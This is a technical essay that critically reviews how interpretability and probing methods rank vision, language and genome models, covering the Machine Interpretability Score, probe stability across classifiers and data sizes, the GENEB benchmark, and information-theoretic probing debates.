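In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) ask, without using a concept library, whether someone who has seen what a unit responds to can predict its response to new images. The task comes from earlier experiments with people. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then says which of two new images, called the queries, activates it more.

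The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) replaces the participant with a measure of image similarity called DreamSim. DreamSim passes two images through several vision models, fine-tuned to match human judgements of similarity, and takes the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of example images $E$, with $E^+$ for the strongly activating examples and $E^-$ for the weakly activating ones. The pull of a query towards the strong examples is

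$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The task is easy if the strongly activating query $q^+$ has a much larger pull than the weakly activating query $q^-$. Zimmermann and colleagues turn this margin into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha \, [\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses. A unit's MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different queries, and a model's score is the average MIS of its units. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

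The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly confidence grows with the margin. Zimmermann and colleagues give its value as 0.16, chosen to match the range of human scores on a random 5% of the units with human ratings (about 38 units). This can't be quite right as printed, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the margin is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would cap every score near 0.65. They report units averaging 0.99, so they probably divide the margin by 0.16 instead.

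There is good evidence that MIS tracks human judgement. The human ratings cover 767 units from nine models, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation between MIS and human scores is 0.98 across models (0.94 for ranks) and 0.80 across single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings limits the single-unit correlation to at most 0.82. They also used MIS to pick units that nobody had rated from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, choosing the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. Compared with random units, participants did better on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones.

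They then computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate image classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

Network Dissection had placed GoogLeNet below ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. The comparison with the MIS ranking isn't exact, because Network Dissection used only the last convolutional layer, while the MIS run used all but the first and last layers. But the rankings probably disagree mainly because the two scores measure different things. If a network has a hundred units that each respond to blue, all of them can get a high MIS, but they add at most one to the count of unique detectors. The two scores therefore shouldn't be treated as alternative measures of the same property, although both are called interpretability.

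### A constant inside the average

Zimmermann and colleagues apply the sigmoid before they average. Because the sigmoid is curved, the constant in the MIS can change the order of two systems, unlike a shared floor or ceiling on a single probe.

Suppose models A and B have two units each, with one task per unit. A's margins are 0.30 and 0.30, and B's are 0.60 and 0.15. The table shows the average score when the margin is divided by different constants.

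| Divisor | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.867 | 0.848 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.818 | 0.816 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.769 | 0.781 | B |

With a small divisor, B's margin of 0.60 is on the flat part of the curve, where it scores little more than a smaller margin would, and the weak unit lowers B's score considerably. With a large divisor, all the margins are on the nearly straight part around zero, so the ranking follows the average margin, which is 0.375 for B and 0.300 for A. As the divisor approaches zero, the score becomes the share of tasks with a positive margin. Increasing the divisor therefore shifts the score from measuring how often the right query wins toward measuring by how much it wins.

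A ranking can reverse only if the models differ in how their margins are spread, as the real models do. Some have a second cluster of units near chance level, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these units account for most of the differences between models. The divisor determines how far above chance a weak unit scores, so it could plausibly affect the ranking.

Zimmermann and colleagues report several robustness checks, but none of them varies $\alpha$:

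- **Similarity measure.** Two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, do as well as DreamSim at matching human scores across the nine models. They do worse on single units, with correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7.
- **Number of tasks.** For GoogLeNet, scores from fewer tasks approach the 20-task score as the number rises.
- **Type of example.** With synthetic images in place of real ones, the correlation with human scores across models is still 0.95.
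- **Harder queries.** Taking queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation, instead of the extremes, lowers the scores. Some models also seem to change places. ConvNeXt-B appears to drop below a version of ViT-B32, while GoogLeNet stays on top.
- **Worst units.** Ranking models by their 5th-percentile unit instead of the average gives a curve of similar shape, with larger differences between models.

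Varying $\alpha$ would take little extra computation, since the image similarities are already available. Refitting it on other random samples of 5% of the rated units would give an obvious range to test.

### 835 models in a narrow band

The average scores of the 835 models range from about 0.80 to 0.91, so neighbouring models differ by 0.00013 on average. A change of 0.001 in one model's score would move it past seven or eight others on average, and past more in the middle of the ranking, where scores are closest together.

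A choice that shifts many units' scores in the same direction is a larger risk here than random noise, because each model has about 84,000 units on average. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues leave out units whose activation never changes, since they have no behaviour to understand. One could also argue for including them at 0.5, because a person shown examples for such a unit could only guess. In 22 of the models, more than 5% of units are constant. If a model scores 0.85 without its constant units, and they make up 5% of the total, including them at 0.5 would lower its average to 0.8325. At the average spacing between models' scores, it would fall more than 130 places.

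An exact rank in the middle of this list therefore means very little. Claims about the ends, such as GoogLeNet's high score, and broad trends, such as the negative correlation with accuracy, are safer because they don't depend on the order of neighbouring models.

### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

Researchers also look for concepts in vision models with trained linear probes, whose weights give a direction in activation space called a concept activation vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted these for 32 concepts, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal. The probes worked well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Noise in the fitting could explain part of the difference, since probes fitted to two samples of the same dataset would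 differ too. Another likely cause is that the same concept appears in different contexts in the two datasets. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built misaligned probes, which rely on features that merely tend to occur with the concept. These probes came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. They argue that ordinary probes, too, are more likely to pick up such correlations than to represent only the intended concept.

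If a probe for boats mostly detects water, comparing two networks by its accuracy could rank them by how well they represent water. Another dataset with the same link between boats and water would give the same ranking, so agreement between datasets isn't sufficient evidence that the probe measures the right thing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging probes by three other kinds of measure: hard accuracy, segmentation scores, and robustness to altered images. In their analysis, probes that accounted for where a concept appears in the image and tolerated shifts in its position were consistently better aligned with the intended concept.

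## Ranking sentence encoders and genome models with different probes

Researchers who fit a probe must choose a classifier and the number of labelled examples to train it on. Both choices can change how models rank, even though the models themselves stay the same. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured this effect for sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. They wanted to probe encoders in languages with little annotated text, so they first needed to know how far they could shrink a probing dataset before the results changed.

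### Seven encoders in 24 settings

Three of the seven encoders are simple baselines: the average of a sentence's word vectors, that average joined with the minimum and maximum, and a recurrent network with random weights. The other four (InferSent, QuickThought, LASER and BERT) are trained networks. The nine English probing tasks range from easy surface properties, such as sentence length, to grammar, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject or whether two neighbouring words are swapped.

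Eger and colleagues fitted four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network), a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and naive Bayes (which treats the coordinates as independent within a class). They trained each on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences, which makes 24 settings per task. The test set always had 10,000 sentences, so the standard error of an accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Test-set noise can reorder encoders that are about a point apart, but not encoders that are much further apart.

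To compare two training sizes $s$ and $t$ for a classifier $c$, they used

$$\text{sim}_c(s,t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^*\big(\mathbf{c}_i(s), \mathbf{c}_i(t)\big)$$

- $\mathbf{c}_i(s)$ is the list of the seven encoders' scores on task $i$ when the classifier trains on $s$ sentences.
- $n$ is the number of tasks, here nine.
- $\rho^*$ is the correlation between the two lists, set to zero if its p-value is above 0.2. Eger and colleagues computed it both as a Spearman correlation, which uses only the encoders' ranks, and as a Pearson correlation, which also uses the distances between scores.

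With seven encoders, the p-value rule sets any correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero. A value of 0.2 can therefore mean that two tasks agree almost perfectly and the other seven show no detectable agreement.

The table gives the worst and the average agreement between training sizes.

| Classifier | Lowest Spearman | Average Spearman | Lowest Pearson | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
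| MLP | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Eger and colleagues give worst-case correlations ranging from 0.2 for naive Bayes to 0.6 for random forest, but the first is a Spearman correlation and the second a Pearson correlation. By Spearman correlation alone, random forest is no more stable than logistic regression.

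Rankings with an average correlation of 0.8 can put different encoders first. If the best of seven encoders drops to fourth place and the other six keep their order, the Spearman correlation is still 0.79.

The least stable training sizes were 2,000 and 100,000 sentences, the two ends of the range tested. If the ranking drifts gradually as the probe gets more data, the ends will agree least with the other sizes, whatever the range is. If the comparison had included 500,000 sentences, 100,000 might have looked much more stable. The instability at 100,000 therefore doesn't necessarily undermine the many published results that use this size, which is the default in SentEval, the standard toolkit for these tasks.

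Changing the classifier had a larger effect. Logistic regression and the MLP agreed well, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.79 over all combinations of training sizes. Each correlated with random forest at about 0.64. Naive Bayes averaged only 0.20 to 0.32 with the other three, and its lowest correlations with logistic regression and the MLP were slightly below zero.

### The region of stability

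Nobody knows the true ranking of these encoders, so Eger and colleagues looked for the settings that most other settings support, much as one might look for the annotator who agrees best with the rest. For each task, they:

1. took every possible ranking of the seven encoders (there are 5,040);
2. found the one with the highest average Spearman correlation to the rankings from the different settings;
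3. gave each setting its own correlation with this consensus ranking, if that was at least 0.75.

Each setting's final score is the sum of its scores on the nine tasks, so the maximum is 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences came first with 7.6, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3), random forest with 100,000 (7.2) and the MLP with 10,000 to 30,000 (6.9 to 7.0). These settings make up the "region of stability". Eger and colleagues recommend the top-scoring one, though its lead is small.

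The region is defined more loosely than its name suggests. The consensus ranking is the same as sorting the encoders by their average rank, so it may not match the ranking that most settings produce, or that any setting produces. A setting can also meet the 0.75 threshold and count as stable even if it ranks the consensus winner fourth.

The region also depends on which probes are in the grid. Logistic regression and the MLP tend to agree and together supply half of the 24 settings, so they shift the consensus towards their own results. With three variants of naive Bayes in the grid instead, the region would probably be somewhere else. A probe library has the same problem when it counts one property twice because it has two datasets for it.

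Eger and colleagues also left class balance, an influential choice, out of the grid. Their appendix shows that on two of four yes/no tasks, encoder scores from data with a 1:5 or 1:10 imbalance typically had zero correlation with scores from balanced data. This makes it hard to accept their statement that class balance seemed less critical than classifier and size.

### Why agreement isn't enough

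Many settings can agree on a ranking and all be wrong. Eger and colleagues concede this and warn against mistaking the region of stability for a "region of truth". Disagreement is still informative, because neither the size of the probe's training set nor the choice of classifier affects what an encoder stores. If two settings rank encoders in opposite orders, at least one of the rankings doesn't accurately reflect what the encoders store.

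This answer works better for training size than for the classifier, because replacing a linear probe with a flexible one can change what is being measured. Naive Bayes also assumes that features are independent, which the coordinates of a sentence vector rarely are, so there is a good case for treating it as an inferior choice. If it is inferior, we can learn little about the other classifiers from its disagreement with them.

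Eger and colleagues then applied the recommended setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most tasks, the encoders' scores in English had no detectable correlation with their scores in the other languages. They take this as a challenge to the region of stability, but the result could have other causes. An encoder may be better at English, and the datasets also differed. The Turkish set for subject-verb distance had 1,642 sentences, and the word-identification task used 30 candidate words instead of 1,000.

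A clearer case of agreement on a misleading ranking comes from genetics. In *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict a gene's functions, as recorded in the Gene Ontology database. One representation they compared, GenePT, is an embedding of a short text about each gene. For about 30% of the genes, software had written that text from Gene Ontology annotations, so it could contain the answers the probe has to predict. The table gives average AUCs for GenePT and two models that take only the protein sequence as input.

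| Representation | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| GenePT text, as found | 0.883 | 0.930 |
| ESM2-650M (protein) | 0.860 | 0.929 |
| GB.Protein-16B (protein) | 0.857 | 0.926 |
| GenePT text, generated summaries removed | 0.849 | 0.920 |

Both probes rank the text above the protein models when the text contains the answers, and below them once the answers are removed. Checking the original ranking by switching probes would therefore have revealed no problem, though the text's lead of 0.001 with the MLP should have looked suspicious.

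Part of the drop comes from losing ordinary information about the genes, but probably not all of it. In a matched comparison, removing generated summaries lowered scores for the affected genes by 0.141, while removing curator-written summaries lowered scores by 0.054. The exact figures are provisional, since the scoring code mishandled ties and Wu and colleagues no longer have the predictions needed to correct them. The size of the effect also depends on the probe. For genes with one to ten publications, removal lowers the score by 0.078 with the linear probe and by 0.033 with the MLP.

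Trying many similar probes doesn't ensure that a ranking holds on different data either. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 image encoders on one set of blood-cell images and checked whether the ranking held on others. It used a linear support vector machine and logistic regression at several regularisation strengths, which control how strongly the fit pulls the weights towards zero. Every linear probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the first set, but the resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.38 with the rankings on the most different set. Scores this close to the maximum make encoders hard to tell apart, which probably contributed to the low correlations.

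### How much data a comparison needs

Some reversals between settings are only noise, and more data will remove them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to estimate how much. A researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the gap $\Delta$ between two probing scores. If each score is within $\Delta/2$ of the best that its classifier could achieve with unlimited data, the order can't reverse. Putting $\Delta/2$ into a textbook bound from learning theory and solving for the number of training examples gives

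$$n = \frac{8}{\Delta^2} \log \frac{2|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of classifiers the probe could become, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, which Zhu and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. Halving the gap quadruples the amount of data needed.

Zhu and colleagues seem to miscount $|\mathcal{F}|$. A logistic regression on BERT's 768 coordinates has 769 parameters. If each can take $2^{32}$ values, there are $(2^{32})^{769}$ possible classifiers, but they count $2^{32} \times 769$, and their published sample sizes match this smaller number. The correct count would multiply the requirement by about 350, so a recommendation of 373,513 examples would become roughly 130 million. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the sizes they recommend, and only their experiments support those sizes.

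The experiments estimate statistical power, the probability that a significance test detects a real difference, by repeatedly drawing part of the test data and counting how often the difference is significant. The usual target is 0.8. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, on whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. A test set of 4,096, with 16,384 training sentences, was enough. The formula gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million training sentences, depending on the pilot, which is 10 to 280 times as many as necessary. Simulating the power directly therefore looks like the better method.

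With BERT on the swapped-words task, Zhu and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish logistic regression from an MLP, even with about 65,000 training sentences. They call such a comparison "collapsed" and advise against collecting more data for it. A ranking would most naturally list it as a tie.

More training data can also change the size of the difference between encoders. The gap between BERT and InferSent on sentence length grew from 0.065 to 0.196 as the training set grew from 768 to about 49,000 sentences. A power analysis that shows a difference is real at one training size doesn't show that the same difference exists at another.

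### GENEB: a nonlinear probe for genome models

Genome models are networks trained on DNA sequences, often by the same methods as language models. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares 40 of them on 100 tasks in 13 categories, such as finding promoters (DNA where a gene's transcription starts). It averages each model's activations over each sequence and fits a logistic regression to the averages. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

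To check whether the ranking depends on the linear probe, they repeated the evaluation with an MLP of 256 hidden units, on 11 models and one task from each category. The models' average scores under the two probes have a rank correlation of 0.973. Ledneva and colleagues describe the top five positions as identical, but their own averages show three pairs of neighbours changing places, one of them near the top:

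| Pair | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| GENERator-1.2B / LucaOne | 0.579 / 0.573 | 0.595 / 0.600 |
| MutBERT / NT-v2-50M | 0.516 / 0.511 | 0.517 / 0.521 |
| GROVER / HyenaDNA | 0.466 / 0.427 | 0.477 / 0.479 |

Three such swaps among 11 models give a rank correlation of 0.973. The first two pairs were already nearly tied, but in the third, GROVER loses a lead of 0.039. Ledneva and colleagues suggest that HyenaDNA's representations benefit from a nonlinear probe.

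They also report a correlation of 0.964 over all 143 combinations of model and task. This figure is less informative than it looks because both probes give high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones, which produces a high correlation even if the models' order within each task changes. Within single tasks, the median correlation is 0.855, and the values range from 0.98 for telling coding from non-coding DNA down to 0.39 for one promoter task and −0.08 for one regulatory task, where the models' scores are very close together.

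The mean over the 13 tasks is about 0.76. Eger and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.78 between logistic regression and an MLP, so rankings on single tasks are about as unstable in GENEB as they were for sentence encoders. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the older one also mixes training sizes and sets weak correlations to zero. GENEB's overall ranking is more stable mainly because it averages over tasks, which cancels many of the differences. Anyone choosing a model for one task doesn't get this benefit.

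### Varying the regularisation

Regularisation strength changed the ranking more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe did. Ledneva and colleagues refitted the logistic regression with its parameter $C$ at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, where a smaller $C$ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the 11 models.

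| Training data | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Ten examples per class | 0.805 | 0.582 |
| Full data | 0.766 | 0.436 |

Ledneva and colleagues read the first row as a sign that intrinsic representation quality determines the ranking when data is scarce. A simpler explanation is that $C$ has almost no effect in that row. With one example from each of two classes, ordinary regularised logistic regression puts the boundary halfway between the two points for any $C$, so the predictions stay the same.

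The last row matters most, because GENEB's main ranking uses the full data. Ledneva and colleagues argue that only extreme values of $C$ change the ranking and that neighbouring values preserve it, but the detailed correlations they give in support are for one and ten examples per class, not for the full data.

LucaOne is the model most sensitive to $C$, with an average MCC that ranges from 0.415 to 0.614. GENERator-3B, which leads the main ranking, varies only between 0.572 and 0.603. If each model had its best $C$, LucaOne would come first. A fair comparison would choose $C$ for each model on separate validation data, which is common practice and wouldn't change the question being asked. So first place in GENEB seems to depend on an admissible choice.

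The broader conclusions change less. Larger models still tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.573 between size and score over all 40 models. Among the 11 retested models, that correlation is 0.89 with the linear probe and 0.86 with the MLP. Scores also fall steeply at every value of $C$ when training data is scarce. Weighting all 100 tasks equally instead of all 13 categories gives a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.988 between the two, although LucaOne and GENERator-1.2B change places here too.

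Conclusions that rest on small gaps are less reliable. Ledneva and colleagues write that encoder models beat decoder models (which read the sequence in one direction) in all six matched pairs. In one pair, the encoder, GENA-LM-Large, leads GenomeOcean-500M by only 0.002. On the 13 tasks of the probe test, GenomeOcean-500M leads 0.536 to 0.530 with the linear probe, and the two tie at 0.535 with the MLP. Encoders still win most of the pairs, but whether they win all six depends on the choice of tasks.

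### What the stability tests hold fixed

All of GENEB's tests use frozen activations averaged over the sequence. Averaging can dilute a signal that sits at one position, and it may suit some ways of splitting DNA into tokens better than others, as Ledneva and colleagues acknowledge. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, tried six ways of combining the activations on five genome models and found that the choice substantially affects scores. They also compared probes on frozen activations with fine-tuning, which retrains the model for the task. Probes reached 95–100% of the fine-tuned score on promoters but only 60–88% on splice sites, where exact position matters.

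In their figures for the combined promoter task, the Nucleotide Transformer ranks last of four models with a frozen probe (0.928, against 0.966 for the leader, GENERator-v2) but first after fine-tuning (0.976 against 0.962). The fine-tuned scores come from other publications that used different procedures, and the gaps are small, so this is weak evidence that a ranking stable across probes could still mislead someone who plans to fine-tune.

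A stable ranking also doesn't show that the models learned anything useful in training. *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven genome models with copies that had random weights on 52 tasks, and found that the copies performed surprisingly well. Random guessing gives an MCC of zero, so a model can score well above zero because of its architecture and tokenizer. The models could well rank differently if their scores were measured relative to those of the random copies.

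## Which probes make a comparison fair

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers who study language models disagreed about which probes to use when comparing representations. Several of them tested their proposals on the same network, ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its bottom layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and two contextual layers above it adjust that vector to the sentence. Does layer 1 or layer 2 better represent parts of speech, such as noun and verb? The answer depends on the measure:

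| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of the same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Description length (lower is better) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |
| Gain over the bottom layer | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| Gain when the probe also sees the bottom layer | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

The first two rows come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), the third from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), and the last two from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021).

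### Subtracting what the probe can memorise

Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can often look up its tag. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such memorising. They built a control task in three steps:

1. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in their usual proportions.
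2. They labelled every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. They trained the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the random tags.

Each word's control tag is random, so the probe can predict it only by memorising it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control tags.

On layer 1, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that have both high accuracy and high selectivity. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

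When researchers use selectivity to compare layers, they subtract a different control accuracy from each layer's accuracy on the real task. The control accuracy is 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2. Layer 2 is 0.6 points behind on the real task, but its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, so its selectivity is higher. If we also divide selectivity by the gap between control accuracy and perfect accuracy, both layers score 0.90.

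Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a shortcut, and that this is harder to do from layer 2. They leave open which layer is better. They describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe on both of their tasks, but in their results a bilinear probe (which scores pairs of words) has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2 when finding which word each word depends on grammatically.

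Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why memorising should count against a probe, since learning words partly requires memory. The objection is even stronger when ranking layers, because control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can recognise the word, which is a property of the layer itself. A layer that loses information about word identity can gain selectivity without representing parts of speech any better. Selectivity therefore seems more useful for choosing a probe for one representation than for ranking two.

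### Using the best probe available

Pimentel and colleagues propose the opposite rule: use whichever probe performs best, however complex it is. They take the aim of probing to be estimating mutual information, the number of bits that a representation $R$ provides about a tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

- $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation.
- $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

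Nobody can compute the second term, $H(T \mid R)$, directly, but a probe's expected loss in bits equals that term plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's errors. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound.

This definition has an awkward consequence. Let $S$ be a sentence and $\text{BERT}(S)$ the vectors that BERT, another language model, computes from it. The vectors can't tell us more about the tags than the sentence does. If BERT never gives two different words-in-context exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they can't tell us less either:

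$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S)$$

A contextual representation must hold exactly as much information about a property as its sentence does, assuming that no two vectors coincide exactly. The assumption is mild, since such coincidences are extremely unlikely. The argument isn't specific to BERT, so all contextual representations that meet the assumption tie on every property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and write that a perfect probe would provide insight into the language but not into the representation.

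In practice, any ranking of such representations by this rule comes from the imperfections of the probes. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. BERT's true gain over fastText can't be negative, because one could in principle read the word off BERT's vector and look up its fastText vector. But the estimated gain was positive in only five languages. In English, BERT led by 0.16 bits. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits that an ideal probe would have found. Each score is a lower bound, so ranking representations by their scores can give a different order from ranking them by their true values.

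Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues raise what is probably the best objection. Like Alain and Bengio's hexadecimal dump of a lion picture, an encrypted document contains all the information of the readable version, and mutual information ignores the work needed to extract it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use a measure that limits this work. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes, such as all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss within that family:

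$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label $Y$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the score reduces to mutual information and the tie returns. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, the score measures the information about $Y$ that a linear classifier can extract from $R$.

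This resolves much of the disagreement, because researchers who choose different $\mathcal{V}$ are asking different questions. Within a family, Pimentel and colleagues' advice is right, because a badly trained probe only adds error. They also acknowledge that "ease of extraction" matters and call for a rigorous definition.

### Whether the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two camps would choose much the same probes. They start by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

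$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, a KL divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true distribution $p$. A low loss can therefore mean that the representation is informative or that the probe has learned the task well, a distinction Hewitt and Liang had drawn. Zhu and Rudzicz show that selectivity, if measured in loss instead of accuracy, has nearly the same error as the gain over a randomised representation. Each error is the difference between the KL terms for the real task and the control.

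The derivation assumes that the random tags are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they aren't, because each word always gets the same random tag and the word can be identified from its representation. This is how a linear probe could predict 71% of the tags. The dependence can also vary between layers, so it may not cancel when we compare two layers.

Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked probes from more than 10,000 hyperparameter settings by both criteria, on text in three languages. The rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call these strong because accuracy and loss under a single control correlate about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison seems to show only that all of these rankings are unstable. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 means that the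 criteria disagree on the order of about 45% of pairs of settings, compared with 50% by chance. Their plots suggest that the criteria share some broad advice, such as using a small amount of weight decay. But the plots don't show that the criteria would choose the same probe, and the experiment didn't test whether the criteria rank representations alike.

### Giving the baseline to the probe

If word identity distorts the comparison between layers, one remedy is to give it to the probe as an extra input. The common alternative is to subtract the score of a baseline $B$, such as the bottom layer. Subtracting the same score from the two contextual layers can't change their order, and it can be misleading about a single layer. Suppose a representation records the part of speech only where the word alone doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score below the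 baseline, although it contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains one probe on the baseline joined with the representation $\phi$, and another on the baseline joined with zeros:

$$\text{score} = \text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

This measure counts only the information that the representation adds. On ELMo, layer 1's lead on parts of speech falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang were partly right, then. Access to word identity explains about half of the gap in this measure, but layer 1 stays ahead of layer 2. Layer 1 also leads on the four other properties tested, with or without the conditioning. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, plain subtraction makes part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that what fades is mostly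 information the bottom layer already had, and that the information missing from the bottom layer persists into much deeper layers.

The method doesn't determine which family of probes to use, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately take no position on that choice. Its results also depend on the baseline, since it measures what context adds when the baseline is the bottom layer but would measure something else if the baseline were another model's vectors.

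### Charging for complexity

Other proposals let the probe be complex but make it pay for this. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the representations. In their online code, the sender and the receiver agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and then:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
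2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, which costs few bits if the predictions are good.
4. They repeat the last two steps at 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, until all the labels are through.

With blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

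where $x$ are the representations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the probe's weights after block $i$. A property that the probe learns from few examples gets a short code. The second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. It adds the loss on the labels to the number of bits needed to describe the weights, given a prior distribution that both sides agreed on in advance.

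Description length can reveal differences that accuracy obscures. On ELMo's bottom layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Description length also ranks the two contextual layers more consistently. The more accurate layer changed with the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Across ten probe sizes, the description length was always 82 to 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 99 to 103 for layer 2.

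This stable ranking is the opposite of the ranking by selectivity because selectivity subtracts the score on random tags. The switch from accuracy to bits has little to do with it. Random tags take 470 kilobits to encode with layer 1 and 612 with layer 2. If we subtract the kilobits needed for the real tags, layer 2 leads again, by 509 to 385.

Voita and Titov's two codes agree for parts of speech, but their results on three other tasks contain reversals, despite their claim that the codes agree. The table gives code lengths in kilobits. Its last row compares the trained layer 2 with the same layer of a copy whose weights above the bottom layer are random.

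| Task | Systems compared | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of named entity | Layer 1 / layer 2 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Relations between nouns | Layer 1 / layer 2 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Words for the same thing (coreference) | Trained / random | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

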